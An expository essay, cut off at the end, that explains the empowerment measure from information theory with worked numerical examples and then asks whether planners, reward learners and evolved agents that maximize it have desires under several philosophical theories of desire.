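# Whether an empowerment maximizer desires control itself or only a computed quantity

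## What does an empowerment maximizer compute, and how does the result guide it?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions could affect what it later senses. Some artificial agents act only to reach or stay in states where this number is high. If such an agent wants anything, it is an open question whether it wants control over the world, a high number from its own calculations, or the reward signal that trains some of these systems.

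Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure called empowerment in 2005. It is unrelated to the political or managerial sense of the word. An "agent" here is anything with sensors and some way of acting, such as a robot, a bacterium, or a marker that a program moves around a grid. An empowerment maximizer is an agent that acts to reach or keep states of high empowerment.

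### Actions as signals

At each time step, the agent takes a sensor reading and then acts. The next state of the world depends on the action, the current state, and sometimes chance, and it produces the next reading. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) call this the perception-action loop in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work. An agent's action can affect its later readings only through the world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated this route as a communication channel, with the agent as the sender when it acts and as the receiver a little later.

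Claude Shannon's information theory, which dates from 1948, supplies the tools for measuring such a line. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and N equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ N bits. Mutual information is the amount by which, on average, learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. For an action A and the reading S′ that follows it,

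I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The first term is the variety of the readings. The second is the uncertainty about the reading that remains once the action is known. An agent whose readings never change scores zero because the first term is zero. An agent in front of a flickering screen that it cannot influence has varied readings, but knowing its action removes none of the uncertainty, so the two terms cancel and the score is again zero.

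Mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each signal. A telegraphist who only ever sends one letter conveys nothing, however good the wire. To describe the wire itself, Shannon took the largest mutual information that any pattern of use could achieve, and called it the channel capacity. Empowerment is the capacity of the line from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

empowerment at s = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

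Here s is the state the agent is in, and p(a) is any assignment of probabilities to its available actions. Written out in full, the quantity to maximize is

I(A; S′ | s) = Σₐ p(a) Σₛ′ p(s′ | a, s) log₂ ( p(s′ | a, s) / p(s′ | s) )

where p(s′ | s) is the probability of a reading averaged over all the actions. The fraction is large when a reading is much likelier after one particular action than it is in general. Which readings count as S′ is up to the designer, and the choice can change the number a great deal.

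The probabilities p(s′ | a, s) have to describe what the action causes. If a robot opens an umbrella only when it rains, its records will show a strong link between open umbrellas and wet ground, even though the umbrella doesn't make the ground wet. Salge and colleagues therefore use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notion of causation, in which the relevant probabilities are those that would hold if someone set the action from outside, regardless of what the agent would otherwise have done.

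One action is often too short a span to reveal much. The n-step version replaces the single action with a sequence of n actions, and S′ with the reading after the last of them. An agent with five available actions has 5ⁿ such sequences, and the calculation treats each sequence as a single action. In the usual form, the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance. Another form lets each action depend on what has happened so far, and it never gives a lower value than the fixed form. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses this second form.

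An agent's empowerment depends on the horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. Salge and colleagues point out that with a one-step horizon, an agent in a small room with space to move one step in any direction scores the same as an agent in an open field. With a hundred-step horizon in a maze of a hundred cells, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so all cells score the same and empowerment can't guide it toward any of them. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after all-powerful beings for whom no situation stands out.

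In a deterministic world, the formula reduces to counting. Each action has exactly one result, so H(S′ | A), the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, is zero. Empowerment is then the maximum of H(S′), the variety of the readings. H(S′) is greatest when every reachable reading is equally likely, which the agent can always arrange by choosing suitable probabilities for its actions. That maximum is log₂ N, where N is the number of distinguishable readings the agent can reach.

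### Two examples in numbers

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) first illustrated empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* with an agent on an infinite grid. The agent senses its position, and with each action it can move one cell in any of the four directions or stay put. One action can take it to five different cells, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Two actions in a row can take it to 13 cells (3.70 bits), and five can take it to 61 (5.93 bits).

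At the end of a blind alley in a maze, the same agent has walls on three sides. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. Four of its five actions leave it in the same cell, and one takes it out. It can reach two cells, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Across the maze, this value ranges from 1 bit in dead ends to 2.32 bits in cells with no walls around them.

The blind alley also shows why the definition takes a maximum over p(a). If the agent picked each of its five actions equally often, it would leave the alley a fifth of the time, and the mutual information would be 0.72 bits. This is below 1 bit only because the four redundant actions together get four times the weight of the useful one. The distortion grows with more redundancy. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, consider a state with a hundred actions, of which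 99 have the same result and one has a different result. Using all hundred equally often gives about 0.08 bits, while the capacity is 1 bit, the correct value for two distinct choices.

The second example adds noise. An agent has two actions, each of which produces its own reading 90% of the time and the other action's reading 10% of the time. By symmetry, the best distribution uses each action half the time. Both readings are then equally likely, so H(S′) is 1 bit. Once the action is known, the remaining uncertainty about the reading is the entropy of a 90/10 split, 0.47 bits. Subtracting gives an empowerment of 0.53 bits.

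So two fairly reliable actions give about half as many bits of empowerment as two perfectly reliable ones. Jung and colleagues interpret empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of successor states, so 0.53 bits corresponds to about 1.4 states. If each action worked only half the time, empowerment would be zero, because the sensor reading would then give no information about the action.

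With more actions and less symmetry, the best probabilities are hard to guess. The standard method for finding them is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts by giving every action the same probability. It then measures how far each action's results differ from the average across all actions, raises the probability of the distinctive actions, lowers the rest, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. It repeats this update until the probabilities stop changing.

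In the blind alley, the algorithm needs only one round. The move out starts with probability 1/5 and its result occurs 1/5 of the time overall, so the algorithm multiplies its weight by 5. The other four actions share a result that occurs 4/5 of the time, so the algorithm multiplies each of their weights by 1.25. After rescaling, the move out has probability 1/2 and the others 1/8 each, and the mutual information is exactly 1 bit.

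The drawback is that the algorithm has to go through every action sequence, and with five actions and ten steps there are nearly ten million of them. Later researchers therefore turned to estimates that a neural network can learn.

### What the agent could do and what it does

The probabilities that achieve the capacity serve only to give the state its score. Salge and colleagues say explicitly that they differ from the probabilities with which an empowerment-driven agent acts, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the maximizing distribution "a device for scoring the state". The agent in the blind alley therefore need not leave half the time, even though the maximizing distribution gives leaving a probability of one half. An agent might work out that an open cell has an empowerment of 2.32 bits, go there, and never move again, and its empowerment would remain 2.32 bits.

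Empowerment measures potential influence. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) suggests imagining the agent's body with its controller removed, an "empty shell", and asking what that body could be made to do in that place. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish potential empowerment from actual empowerment, which counts only the actions that the agent's preferences leave open. In an example they borrow from Polani, a footballer with the ball has a lot of potential influence over where it goes next. In front of an open goal, the wish to score leaves one sensible option, so the player's actual empowerment is small, even though the player could still kick the ball anywhere.

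Their illustration is a small maze with three actions. Left and right each lead to a spot that the agent can never leave. One spot has cheese and the other gives a shock, and which is which is random. The third action leads to a cue that shows where the cheese is. At the start the agent's potential empowerment is 1 bit, because it doesn't know where the cheese is and so expects the same observation from left and right, but a different one from the cue. Inside a trap its potential empowerment is 0 bits. After it visits the cue, the three actions lead to three different expected observations, so its potential empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Yet an agent that likes cheese always goes to the cue and then to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is zero throughout.

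The maze figures are computed from the agent's beliefs about the maze, which in that example are correct. Wilson and colleagues call empowerment objective when it is computed from the true effects of actions and subjective when it is computed from the agent's beliefs. The two differ when those beliefs are wrong.

### Three ways to build one

A score for each state affects behaviour only if something connects it to the agent's actions, and there are three quite different ways of doing this. Describing them requires some terms from machine learning. A *world model* is the agent's internal representation of what follows from each action in each state. A *policy* determines which action the agent takes in a given state. A *reward signal* is a number that strengthens or weakens a learning system's preceding behaviour. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to collect as much reward as possible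 over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

**The planner.** A planner has a world model and no reward signal. In the experiment of Klyubin and colleagues, the agent controls a cart on a track, with a pole that swings on a hinge on top. It can push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. At every step it does the following:

1. It predicts the state that each of the two pushes would lead to.
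2. For each predicted state it computes the ten-step empowerment, that is, how much the 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes could determine the angle of the pole.
3. It makes the push that leads to the higher figure.

The agent balances the pole, though nobody gave it that task. Once the pole leans beyond a certain angle, it will fall whatever the agent does, so empowerment there is zero. Near the vertical, the agent can still send the pole either way, so empowerment is higher. Some leaning positions, with the pole already swinging back towards the vertical, have up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than the upright position, but the agent cannot reach them by its own pushes and stay there, so it ends up balancing.

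In that study the experimenters gave the planner the true equations of motion, whereas the planner of Jung and colleagues has to learn them. It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, records what happens when it acts, fits a statistical model to the records, and computes empowerment from that model, which it updates as the records grow. Early on, its empowerment estimates may be far from the true values, but it still uses them to choose its actions.

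Reinforcement learning normally relies on a reward from outside the agent, such as points in a game. In Mohamed and Rezende's *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the reward instead comes from the critic, a component of the agent's own decision-making system, and equals the agent's estimated empowerment. A learning method such as Q-learning, which learns from rewards how good each action is in each state, then shapes the policy.

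Some methods avoid the heavy computation of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm by training a neural network to guess, from a starting state and a final state, which actions the agent took in between. If the guesses are good, the final state must carry a lot of information about the actions. The quality of the guesses, at least when averaged exactly, gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound gets closer to the true value as the network improves.

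*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to much larger environments, using a set of skills and a separate policy. Training pushes the skills toward outcomes different enough for a classifier to tell which skill was running. A state's estimated empowerment is higher when the agent can carry out a greater number of distinguishable skills from it. The policy receives this estimate as its reward, so it learns to go where many skills are available. The paper describes the policy as building up empowerment, which the skills then use.

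They tested the method in a version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory. The agent learned to gather wood, make tools, fight zombies and build a sort of shelter. It reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements without any reward for them, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without outside rewards. They report that an agent rewarded only for staying alive did not learn the more complex crafting.

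Some reward learners blur the line between scoring and acting. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a reward for each single step:

reward = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's policy and q is a network's guess at the action, given the states before and after it. The reward is high when the action was hard to predict beforehand and easy to recover afterwards. The average reward cannot exceed the state's empowerment, and equals it only if the agent chooses actions with the probabilities that achieve the capacity. An agent with this reward has a reason to use its options as well as to have them. Belikov notes that the policy may learn to do both at once, and that "empowerment maximisation" has come to mean both. Mohamed and Rezende separate the two, so their agent uses the capacity-achieving distribution for internal planning and follows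 another policy when it acts.

An as-if agent behaves as though it maximized empowerment but does not compute it. Something outside the agent may compute it, or nothing may. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* describes the first case, in which a designer computes empowerment and uses it as the fitness score in an artificial evolution. The agent then "need not know anything about empowerment".

They did this with sensors. A program placed agents on a grid with a signal source at the centre and gave them different arrangements of detectors around their bodies. It scored each arrangement by the agent's four-step empowerment, minus a small penalty for each detector, then kept the five best and made altered copies of them for the next round. Agents up to 11 cells from the source evolved a blob of detectors that gave their approximate position, while those farther out evolved an arc that gave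 only the direction of the source. The agents had no representation of their empowerment or of the selection process.

That experiment evolved only bodies. Salge and colleagues describe another, by Philippe Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, that evolved the behaviour of a whole population. Each agent could sense only how many others were in each direction. An agent far from the rest could not change what it sensed by moving, and one in a dense crowd could not move. The evolved populations formed clusters and other structures between these extremes.

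### Why Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it

The three designs descend from a question about animals. *Empowerment*, the second of Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's 2005 papers, starts from the observation that a single wrong action can kill. The usual explanation of how animals cope is that evolution has biased them towards the right behaviour. The three researchers doubted that this could be enough, because evolution works on finite and often small populations and death gives only sparse feedback. They hypothesized that animals might benefit from a quantity they could assess on the spot, one that rises in promising situations and falls in dangerous ones long before anything dies.

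Many such quantities are specific to a species, such as the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, or the money in a person's bank account. The authors argued that more of each brings more options. They also drew on the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players noticed the value of mobility, the number of moves open to a player. Counting moves is too crude for animals, but channel capacity allows for different actions having the same effect and the same action having different effects.

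Salge and colleagues list three intended properties of the measure. It is *local*, because an agent needs to know only what its own actions do nearby. It is *universal*, because the same formula applies to a bacterium, a robot, and an animal whose body has changed. It is *task-independent*, because the formula contains no goal. Their opening example is a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have not worked out how it would affect their chances of survival. Having options serves as a proxy for being prepared, which in turn serves as a proxy for fitness.

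In the original maze, cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to every other cell, so measuring the nearby surroundings gave some information about the whole maze. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a simulation of a hundred cells with the same rules throughout. Salge and colleagues concede that no one knows in general when the relation holds, and that it must fail if something important lies just beyond the horizon. They also warn against using empowerment where the desired state offers few options, because a maximizer will not go there.

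The survey gives a weak and a strong version of the biological hypothesis, and regards neither as established. On the weak version, evolution has produced organisms that behave *as if* they were maximizing their empowerment when they have no specific goal. An animal could do this through a few inherited habits or an approximation that is easy to compute. On the strong version, the organism actually computes its empowerment, and anyone who holds this view would have to explain how a nervous system does the calculation. The survey mentions the strong version for completeness but does not defend it for living things. It is much easier to check in an artificial agent, because one can read the program. The strong version is true of the planner, while an as-if agent satisfies only the weak one.

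## Does such a system have desires at all?

Asking what an empowerment maximizer wants assumes that it wants something. Whether a state inside an agent is a desire is a separate question from what the desire is for, which philosophers call its object. Someone watching a dog scratch at a door may be sure that the dog wants something without knowing whether it wants to go out or to reach the cat. The first question to settle is whether the system has a desire, and for that purpose "high empowerment" can serve as a placeholder for the object.

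Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) begins with the usual effects of desire. Someone who wants tea tends to make some, enjoys the thought of it, keeps thinking about it and judges it a good idea. Each of the main theories treats one of these effects, or something underlying them, as essential. The choice seldom matters for people, because the effects usually occur together, but it matters for an empowerment maximizer, which has some of them without the others.

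### Disposition, function and interpretation

On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The philosopher Michael Smith has defended a version of this theory. Robert Stalnaker's version defines belief and desire together, so that a desire disposes the agent to act in ways that would bring about its object if the agent's beliefs were true. Without the reference to beliefs, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter, because she is disposed to do it.

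The planner fits this theory easily if its world model counts as its beliefs. If the pole-balancer's model predicted higher empowerment from the opposite push, the agent would make that push, even if the prediction were wrong. But the disposition is short-sighted, because the planner compares only states that are one push away. It would never accept a drop in empowerment now to reach a much better state later, whereas people who want something will usually accept a temporary setback to get it.

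The reward learner is harder to classify, because a trained policy may turn sensor readings straight into actions without predicting anything. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that on Stalnaker's theory even a simple reinforcement learner could have beliefs, provided it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals. If someone rebuilt its maze, the learner would probably keep heading for where the junction used to be until further training corrected it. Stalnaker could describe that as acting on a false belief about where the junction is.

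The as-if agent fails the test. The agents in the evolved populations described earlier had no beliefs about empowerment, so they could not have believed that any action was likely to raise their empowerment. They might have wanted to be near other agents, but that is a different desire.

Critics think the action-based theory attributes desires too readily. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, recounts Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Most people hesitate to say that he wants the radios on. Similarly, the planner moves to open positions without enjoying them and can give no reason for choosing them.

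Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold that a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions that bring about its object, not just a state that disposes someone to act that way. Their theory handles Dennis Stampe's case of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, becomes nervous, and double-faults as a result. The belief disposes him to double-fault, but it is not a desire to do so, because producing double faults is not its function.

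A state usually gets its function from its history. Natural selection preserves hearts because they pump blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function. Butlin (2022), following Nicholas Shea, holds in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that learning from feedback can also confer functions, because training preserves some features of a system because of their effects. The reward learner's dispositions therefore have functions. The planner's empowerment score was never subject to selection or reward, so it has a function only if an engineer's purpose can supply one.

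The as-if agent has a better claim to desires on this theory than on Smith's or Stalnaker's. If selection preserved an internal state because the movements it caused raised empowerment, then the state's function is to produce those movements, whether or not the agent can compute anything. The evolved arrangements of detectors don't qualify, because they have functions but don't produce actions. An animal that keeps its options open by accident, without such selection, doesn't qualify either.

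Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett focus less on a system's internal workings. On their interpretationist view, having a desire means behaving in ways that an interpreter can make sense of as rational attempts to satisfy it. Dennett adds that describing a system in terms of desires must explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would, which rules out thermometers. The planner plausibly qualifies. An onlooker who knew nothing of its code but assumed that it wanted to keep its options open could predict that it would balance a pole and avoid dead ends, two behaviours with little else in common.

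Since only behaviour counts on this view, a planner and an as-if agent that behaved alike in every situation would either both have desires or both lack them. Existing as-if agents are much simpler than one that could match a planner. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that even an interpretationist would credit an earthworm with desires, because a mechanical explanation probably accounts for its behaviour just as well. The same goes for an agent that follows an evolved rule about how closely to approach the crowd.

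They also propose a restriction that excludes marionettes. A marionette could behave as richly as a person, but the explanation of each movement depends on the puppeteer's thoughts about that very movement, so the marionette has no desires of its own. None of the three designs is controlled this way. The experimenters who built the pole-balancer chose its formula but did not tell it to balance the pole.

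### Reward and learning

According to the reward theory of desire, to desire something for its own sake is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Fred Dretske proposed a forerunner, Timothy Schroeder developed the theory in 2004, and Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly defended it in 2014. They use "reward" in a technical sense, to mean whatever triggers a particular kind of learning.

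As Pober describes it, the system Arpaly and Schroeder have in mind continually computes the reward the organism is receiving and the reward it expects next. The difference between the reward received and the reward previously expected serves as a learning signal, which makes the behaviour that led to that outcome more or less likely in future. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, an inexperienced dancer steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he desires the smile, or what it stands for.

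The reward learner meets this condition, or comes close to it. It also resembles an animal more than most reinforcement learners do. Haas's *Reinforcement learning* describes a puzzle from the neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield. A video game awards points, but animals in nature receive no score, so they must derive rewards from their own sensory observations. Mohamed and Rezende's learner does much the same, since its own critic computes the reward.

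The planner has no reward signal, so none of its representations drive reward-based learning, and on this theory it has no desires. This is also true of Jung and colleagues' planner, which does learn, but only a model of its surroundings. It corrects that model by comparing predictions with results, whether the results raised or lowered its empowerment. The as-if agent has no desires either, at least none for empowerment.

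The reward theory has a surprising consequence. Suppose that a planner and a reward learner both start in the blind alley of the maze, walk out to an open cell and stay there. An observer couldn't tell them apart, yet on the reward theory only the reward learner wants something. On action-based theories, how they came to behave this way matters little. The reward theory also allows desire without any matching behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a creature could desire sunny days without being moved to do anything about them and without feeling better when the sun came out. Likewise, a reward learner with its motors disconnected could keep its desire, while a planner that seeks out open cells would have none.

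Arpaly and Schroeder accept such results because they think desire is a natural kind, like water. People knew water by its look and taste long before they knew it was H₂O, and a liquid with the same look and taste but a different composition would not be water. In the same way, states of the reward system turned out to be what causes the actions and feelings that people associate with desire. Pober shares this approach and describes the reward system by what it computes, so a machine could have one without the dopamine circuit that does the computing in mammals.

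The approach less clearly rules out the planner. Its method is to identify what produces motivated action in a given group of creatures, which may be the reward system in humans and other mammals but is a comparison of predicted empowerments in the planner. The planner lacks desires only if the mechanism found in mammals is also the standard for machines. Someone who instead defines desire by its role in producing action can say that the planner has desires that work differently.

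Reviewing Schroeder's 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one critic objects that he slides between two senses of "reward": the everyday sense of getting something one wants, and the technical sense of whatever reinforces behaviour. A theory of reinforcement reveals the nature of desire only if the two senses coincide. The objection is especially strong for artificial learners, since engineers call a number "the reward" because of what it does to the network's settings. The reviewer of the 2014 book, in the same journal, suggests that only some desires may come from reward-based learning, while others come from judgements about what would be best. If so, the planner's lack of a reward signal would not settle whether it has desires.

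The case for the planner having desires is stronger on Haas's valuational theory, which holds that to desire something is to attribute a subjective reward or expected value to it, below the level of conscious thought. She characterizes reward as a quantity of intrinsic desirability assigned to a state. The planner assigns each predicted state a number and heads for the highest, so it plausibly qualifies, even though it has no reward signal in the sense of a number that changes its later behaviour. Expected value would not help it qualify, because that term means the total future reward a state is likely to lead to.

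### When training stops

Engineers often train a system until it performs well and then fix its policy. On the reward theory, whether the system still has desires depends on exactly what they switch off. Schroeder's theory concerns standing desires, the kind a person keeps while asleep or under anaesthetic. A system has a standing desire if it is organized so that representations of the desired thing would contribute to a reward signal if they occurred. Pober compares this to the connection between a light bulb and a switch, which exists whether or not anyone presses the switch.

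If the engineers pause the reward learner but leave all its parts in place, it keeps its desire, as a sleeping person does. If they copy only the policy to a robot, without the critic and the learning rule, the robot has no desire, even though it moves exactly as the original did, because nothing in it can turn a representation into a reward signal. In an intermediate case, the critic still computes its number but nothing adjusts the policy in response. Arpaly and Schroeder define a reward by the learning it triggers, so the number is no longer a reward, and the desire is probably gone too.

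Action-based theorists would say the copied policy wants whatever it wanted before, because its dispositions are the same. The function-based theory has the same implication, because freezing a policy doesn't change the history that gave it its function.

### Expected reward

On Pober's revised reward theory, to desire something is to expect, through the system that predicts reward, that it will be rewarding. In one of his examples, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. In another, Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child, buys one, salivates as he unwraps it, and finds it much too sweet. On the original theory, Marge seems to have desired the frog legs all along, because her brain treated them as a reward, while Homer didn't desire the chocolate. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that both were mistaken about what they desired.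 Pober thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate and Marge didn't yet want the frog legs.

His main argument is that desires cause people to go and get things, so they must be active beforehand, but the system registers received reward only once the thing has arrived. He supports this with an experiment that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues published in 1992, in which monkeys could earn apple juice by pressing the correct lever when a light came on. In early trials, the monkeys' dopamine neurons became more active when the juice arrived. After training, the neurons responded to the light and no longer to the juice.

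Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, and that the difference lies in what a person should do with each. Someone who believes that tomorrow will be sunny should give up the belief if it rains, while someone who wants tomorrow to be sunny should make it sunny if they have a machine that controls the weather.

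For the reward learner, the revision changes when the desire begins. On the original theory, a learner could desire high empowerment before its first step, because its critic is already set up to reward it. On the revised theory, it starts out like Marge, without the desire, and acquires it as it learns to predict where reward will come from. In Q-learning, the stored estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring are the obvious counterpart of expected reward in a brain. A learner that still expects high reward from a room that has since been bricked up is like Homer, and on the revised theory it wants to go there.

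The frozen learner, a Q-learner with fixed estimates, becomes harder to classify. It still has expectations and acts on them, which seems to be enough for desire under Pober's short definition. But he also identifies the desire with a standing readiness to produce a learning signal in response to cues, and freezing removes that readiness. The revision brings the planner closer to having desires, but it still doesn't qualify. The planner computes its scores early enough for them to motivate its actions, but they are not predictions of any reward.

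### Pleasure and goodness

Two further theories set conditions that none of the designs clearly meets. On the pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming true and displeasure in its seeming false. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, revises this because some desires disappear once the person expects to satisfy them. His example is Charlotte, who wants to see an obscure sport again only as long as she doesn't know whether she will. On his version, to desire something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in it when one imagines it, or displeasure when one imagines its absence.

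The planner does something like imagining, since it simulates states it isn't in and gives some of them higher scores, but there is no reason to think it feels anything as it does so. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that if the pleasure-based theory is true and artificial systems can't be conscious, then those systems have no desires. They prefer to reject the theory, because an agent could conceivably act from moral duty without any pleasure.

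On the good-based theory, to desire something is to believe that it is good or, in Stampe and Graham Oddie's version, for it to appear good. The planner's scores alone don't make open positions appear good to it, because the same scores would lead it into dead ends if a programmer told it to pick the lowest instead of the highest. Defenders could answer that the scores and the rule for choosing among them together amount to an appearance of goodness. The theory has a similar difficulty with animals, because rats seem to want to escape cats without having any notion of the good.

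With high empowerment as the supposed object, the verdicts are these:

| Theory | Planner | Reward learner, in training | As-if agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based | Yes | Yes, if its policy embodies beliefs | No |
| Function-based | Only if design confers functions | Yes | Yes, if selected for empowerment |
| Interpretationist | Probably | Probably | Only if its behaviour is rich enough |
| Reward | No | Yes | No |
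| Revised reward | No | Yes, once it expects reward | No |
| Valuational | Probably | Yes | No |
| Pleasure-based | No, unless it can feel | No, unless it can feel | No, unless it can feel |
| Good-based | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |

### Agency and acting for reasons

An agent in the philosophical sense does more than respond to its surroundings. Butlin argues that reinforcement learners are agents in a minimal sense, far short of human deliberation. On his account, a minimal agent must learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, and its learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how one output makes later success possible.

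He contrasts AlexNet, an image classifier, with DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the score. AlexNet learned to label pictures by comparing its answers with the correct ones. Its labels had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to do one thing for the sake of another. DQN could, because its learning method passes credit for a high score back to the earlier moves that made it possible, even if those moves earned nothing at the time. An empowerment learner trained in this way can learn to cross a narrow corridor, where empowerment is low, to reach an open area beyond it.

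Butlin holds that a frozen system remains an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of history. If the reward theory is also true, the robot with the copied policy is an agent that has lost its desires. Butlin denies that a system trained by imitation to copy a reinforcement learner's every move is an agent, because its own training was never sensitive to what its actions led to. An empowerment maximizer's copy trained by imitation would therefore be a very convincing as-if agent.

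Planning with a model a programmer supplied is not enough for agency either, because it involves no learning. This excludes the pole-balancer, which was given the true equations of motion. Jung and colleagues' planner is a borderline case. It learns, but Butlin also requires that the learning serve to promote a particular kind of feedback, and the planner calculates empowerment for itself.

Butlin's later paper *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) argues that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to look ahead can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. An empowerment maximizer would have the strongest claim if it both learned from reward and searched ahead with a world model. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead holds that an agent's essential property is its ability to model what would happen if it acted in various ways.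 The planner has that ability, since computing empowerment means comparing the results of actions it may never take, whereas a reward learner without a world model may lack it.

Agency of this kind doesn't establish that a system has desires. Butlin says that his account of goals is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

### How much a desire requires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the most generous case for artificial desire. Their main examples are language agents, programs that combine a large language model with stored memories and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited other residents and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent has desires on most theories, including Jerry Fodor's, which requires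 states that have meaning, cause behaviour, and largely obey the generalizations of everyday psychology. The sentence about the party has a meaning and shapes what the agent does.

The empowerment planner is a weaker case of desire on Fodor's theory because it represents how much empowerment each state offers but doesn't represent high empowerment as a goal. The goal lies in the rule that picks the highest empowerment value.

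Critics doubt that storing a goal is enough for having a desire, even in language agents. Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, argues that looking closely at their behaviour and architecture casts doubt on whether they have the relevant mental states. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) disputes the further step to well-being, arguing that the leading versions of the theories Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on don't imply that current systems have it.

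People who doubt that such a system has desires think a desire does much more than pick out a target. On the holistic theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state is a desire if it plays enough of the usual roles, which include moving the creature to act, giving pleasure, drawing its attention to relevant information and making the desired thing seem worthwhile. The planner's score only selects the next action. It doesn't make the planner notice an opening door that it would otherwise have missed, and it never competes with another desire. Action-based theorists reply that selecting actions is the only role that matters. This disagreement is about what "desire" means, and further facts about the program won't resolve it.

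Wilson and colleagues distinguish empowerment from desire. In their framework, called active inference, an agent's desire-like states are preferences over observations, which it holds separately from its beliefs and combines with them to choose actions. They use empowerment to measure how much agency the whole system has. An agent whose only principle was to raise its empowerment would have no preferred observations, and so no desires in this framework's sense, unless it could observe its own empowerment and prefer high readings.

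The strictest requirement comes from Dennett, who came to think late in his career that genuine minds need parts that themselves have simpler forms of caring. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk that develops the idea, compares a corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation still aims at profit when it replaces an employee, but a club's aims change when members join or leave, because those aims are made up of what its members care about. On this view, systems such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo don't really care about winning. An empowerment maximizer is more like the corporation. New sensors would change which states score highest but not the formula the agent maximizes, and none of its parts cares about the result.

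## What makes a desire about one thing rather than another?

The object of a desire determines its satisfaction condition, meaning what must be true for the desire to be fulfilled, whether or not anyone finds out. Suppose a woman posts a letter and wants it to reach her brother. If it reaches him, her desire is fulfilled, even if she never learns that it did. If a neighbour wrongly tells her that it arrived, her desire only seems fulfilled. If she forgets about the letter while it is still in a sorting office, her desire ends unfulfilled.

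Contentment is a poor guide to fulfilment. Peter Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, describes Annie, who wants a ham sandwich, eats one, and is still hungry. She got what she wanted and it didn't content her. If she had eaten a cheese sandwich instead, it might have pleased her more than the ham, though it was not what she wanted. (Baumann uses "satisfaction condition" for whatever brings contentment and "fulfillment condition" for what this section calls the satisfaction condition.)

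The object of a desire can also be narrower than the thing a person reaches for. Baumann points out that if Chuck wanted to drink the hemlock in front of him, he may have wanted to die, or he may just have been thirsty. Similarly, an agent that leaves a blind alley for an open cell gets more control, a higher estimate of its empowerment and, if it is a reward learner, more reward. It may have wanted any of these.

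### Russell's restless animals

Bertrand Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), tried to explain desire without assuming that a creature has its goal in mind. Psychoanalysis had persuaded him that people are often wrong about their own motives, as when they believe they punish wrongdoers to reform them but are acting on an impulse to hurt people they hate. Animals can't report their motives, so an observer has only their actions as evidence.

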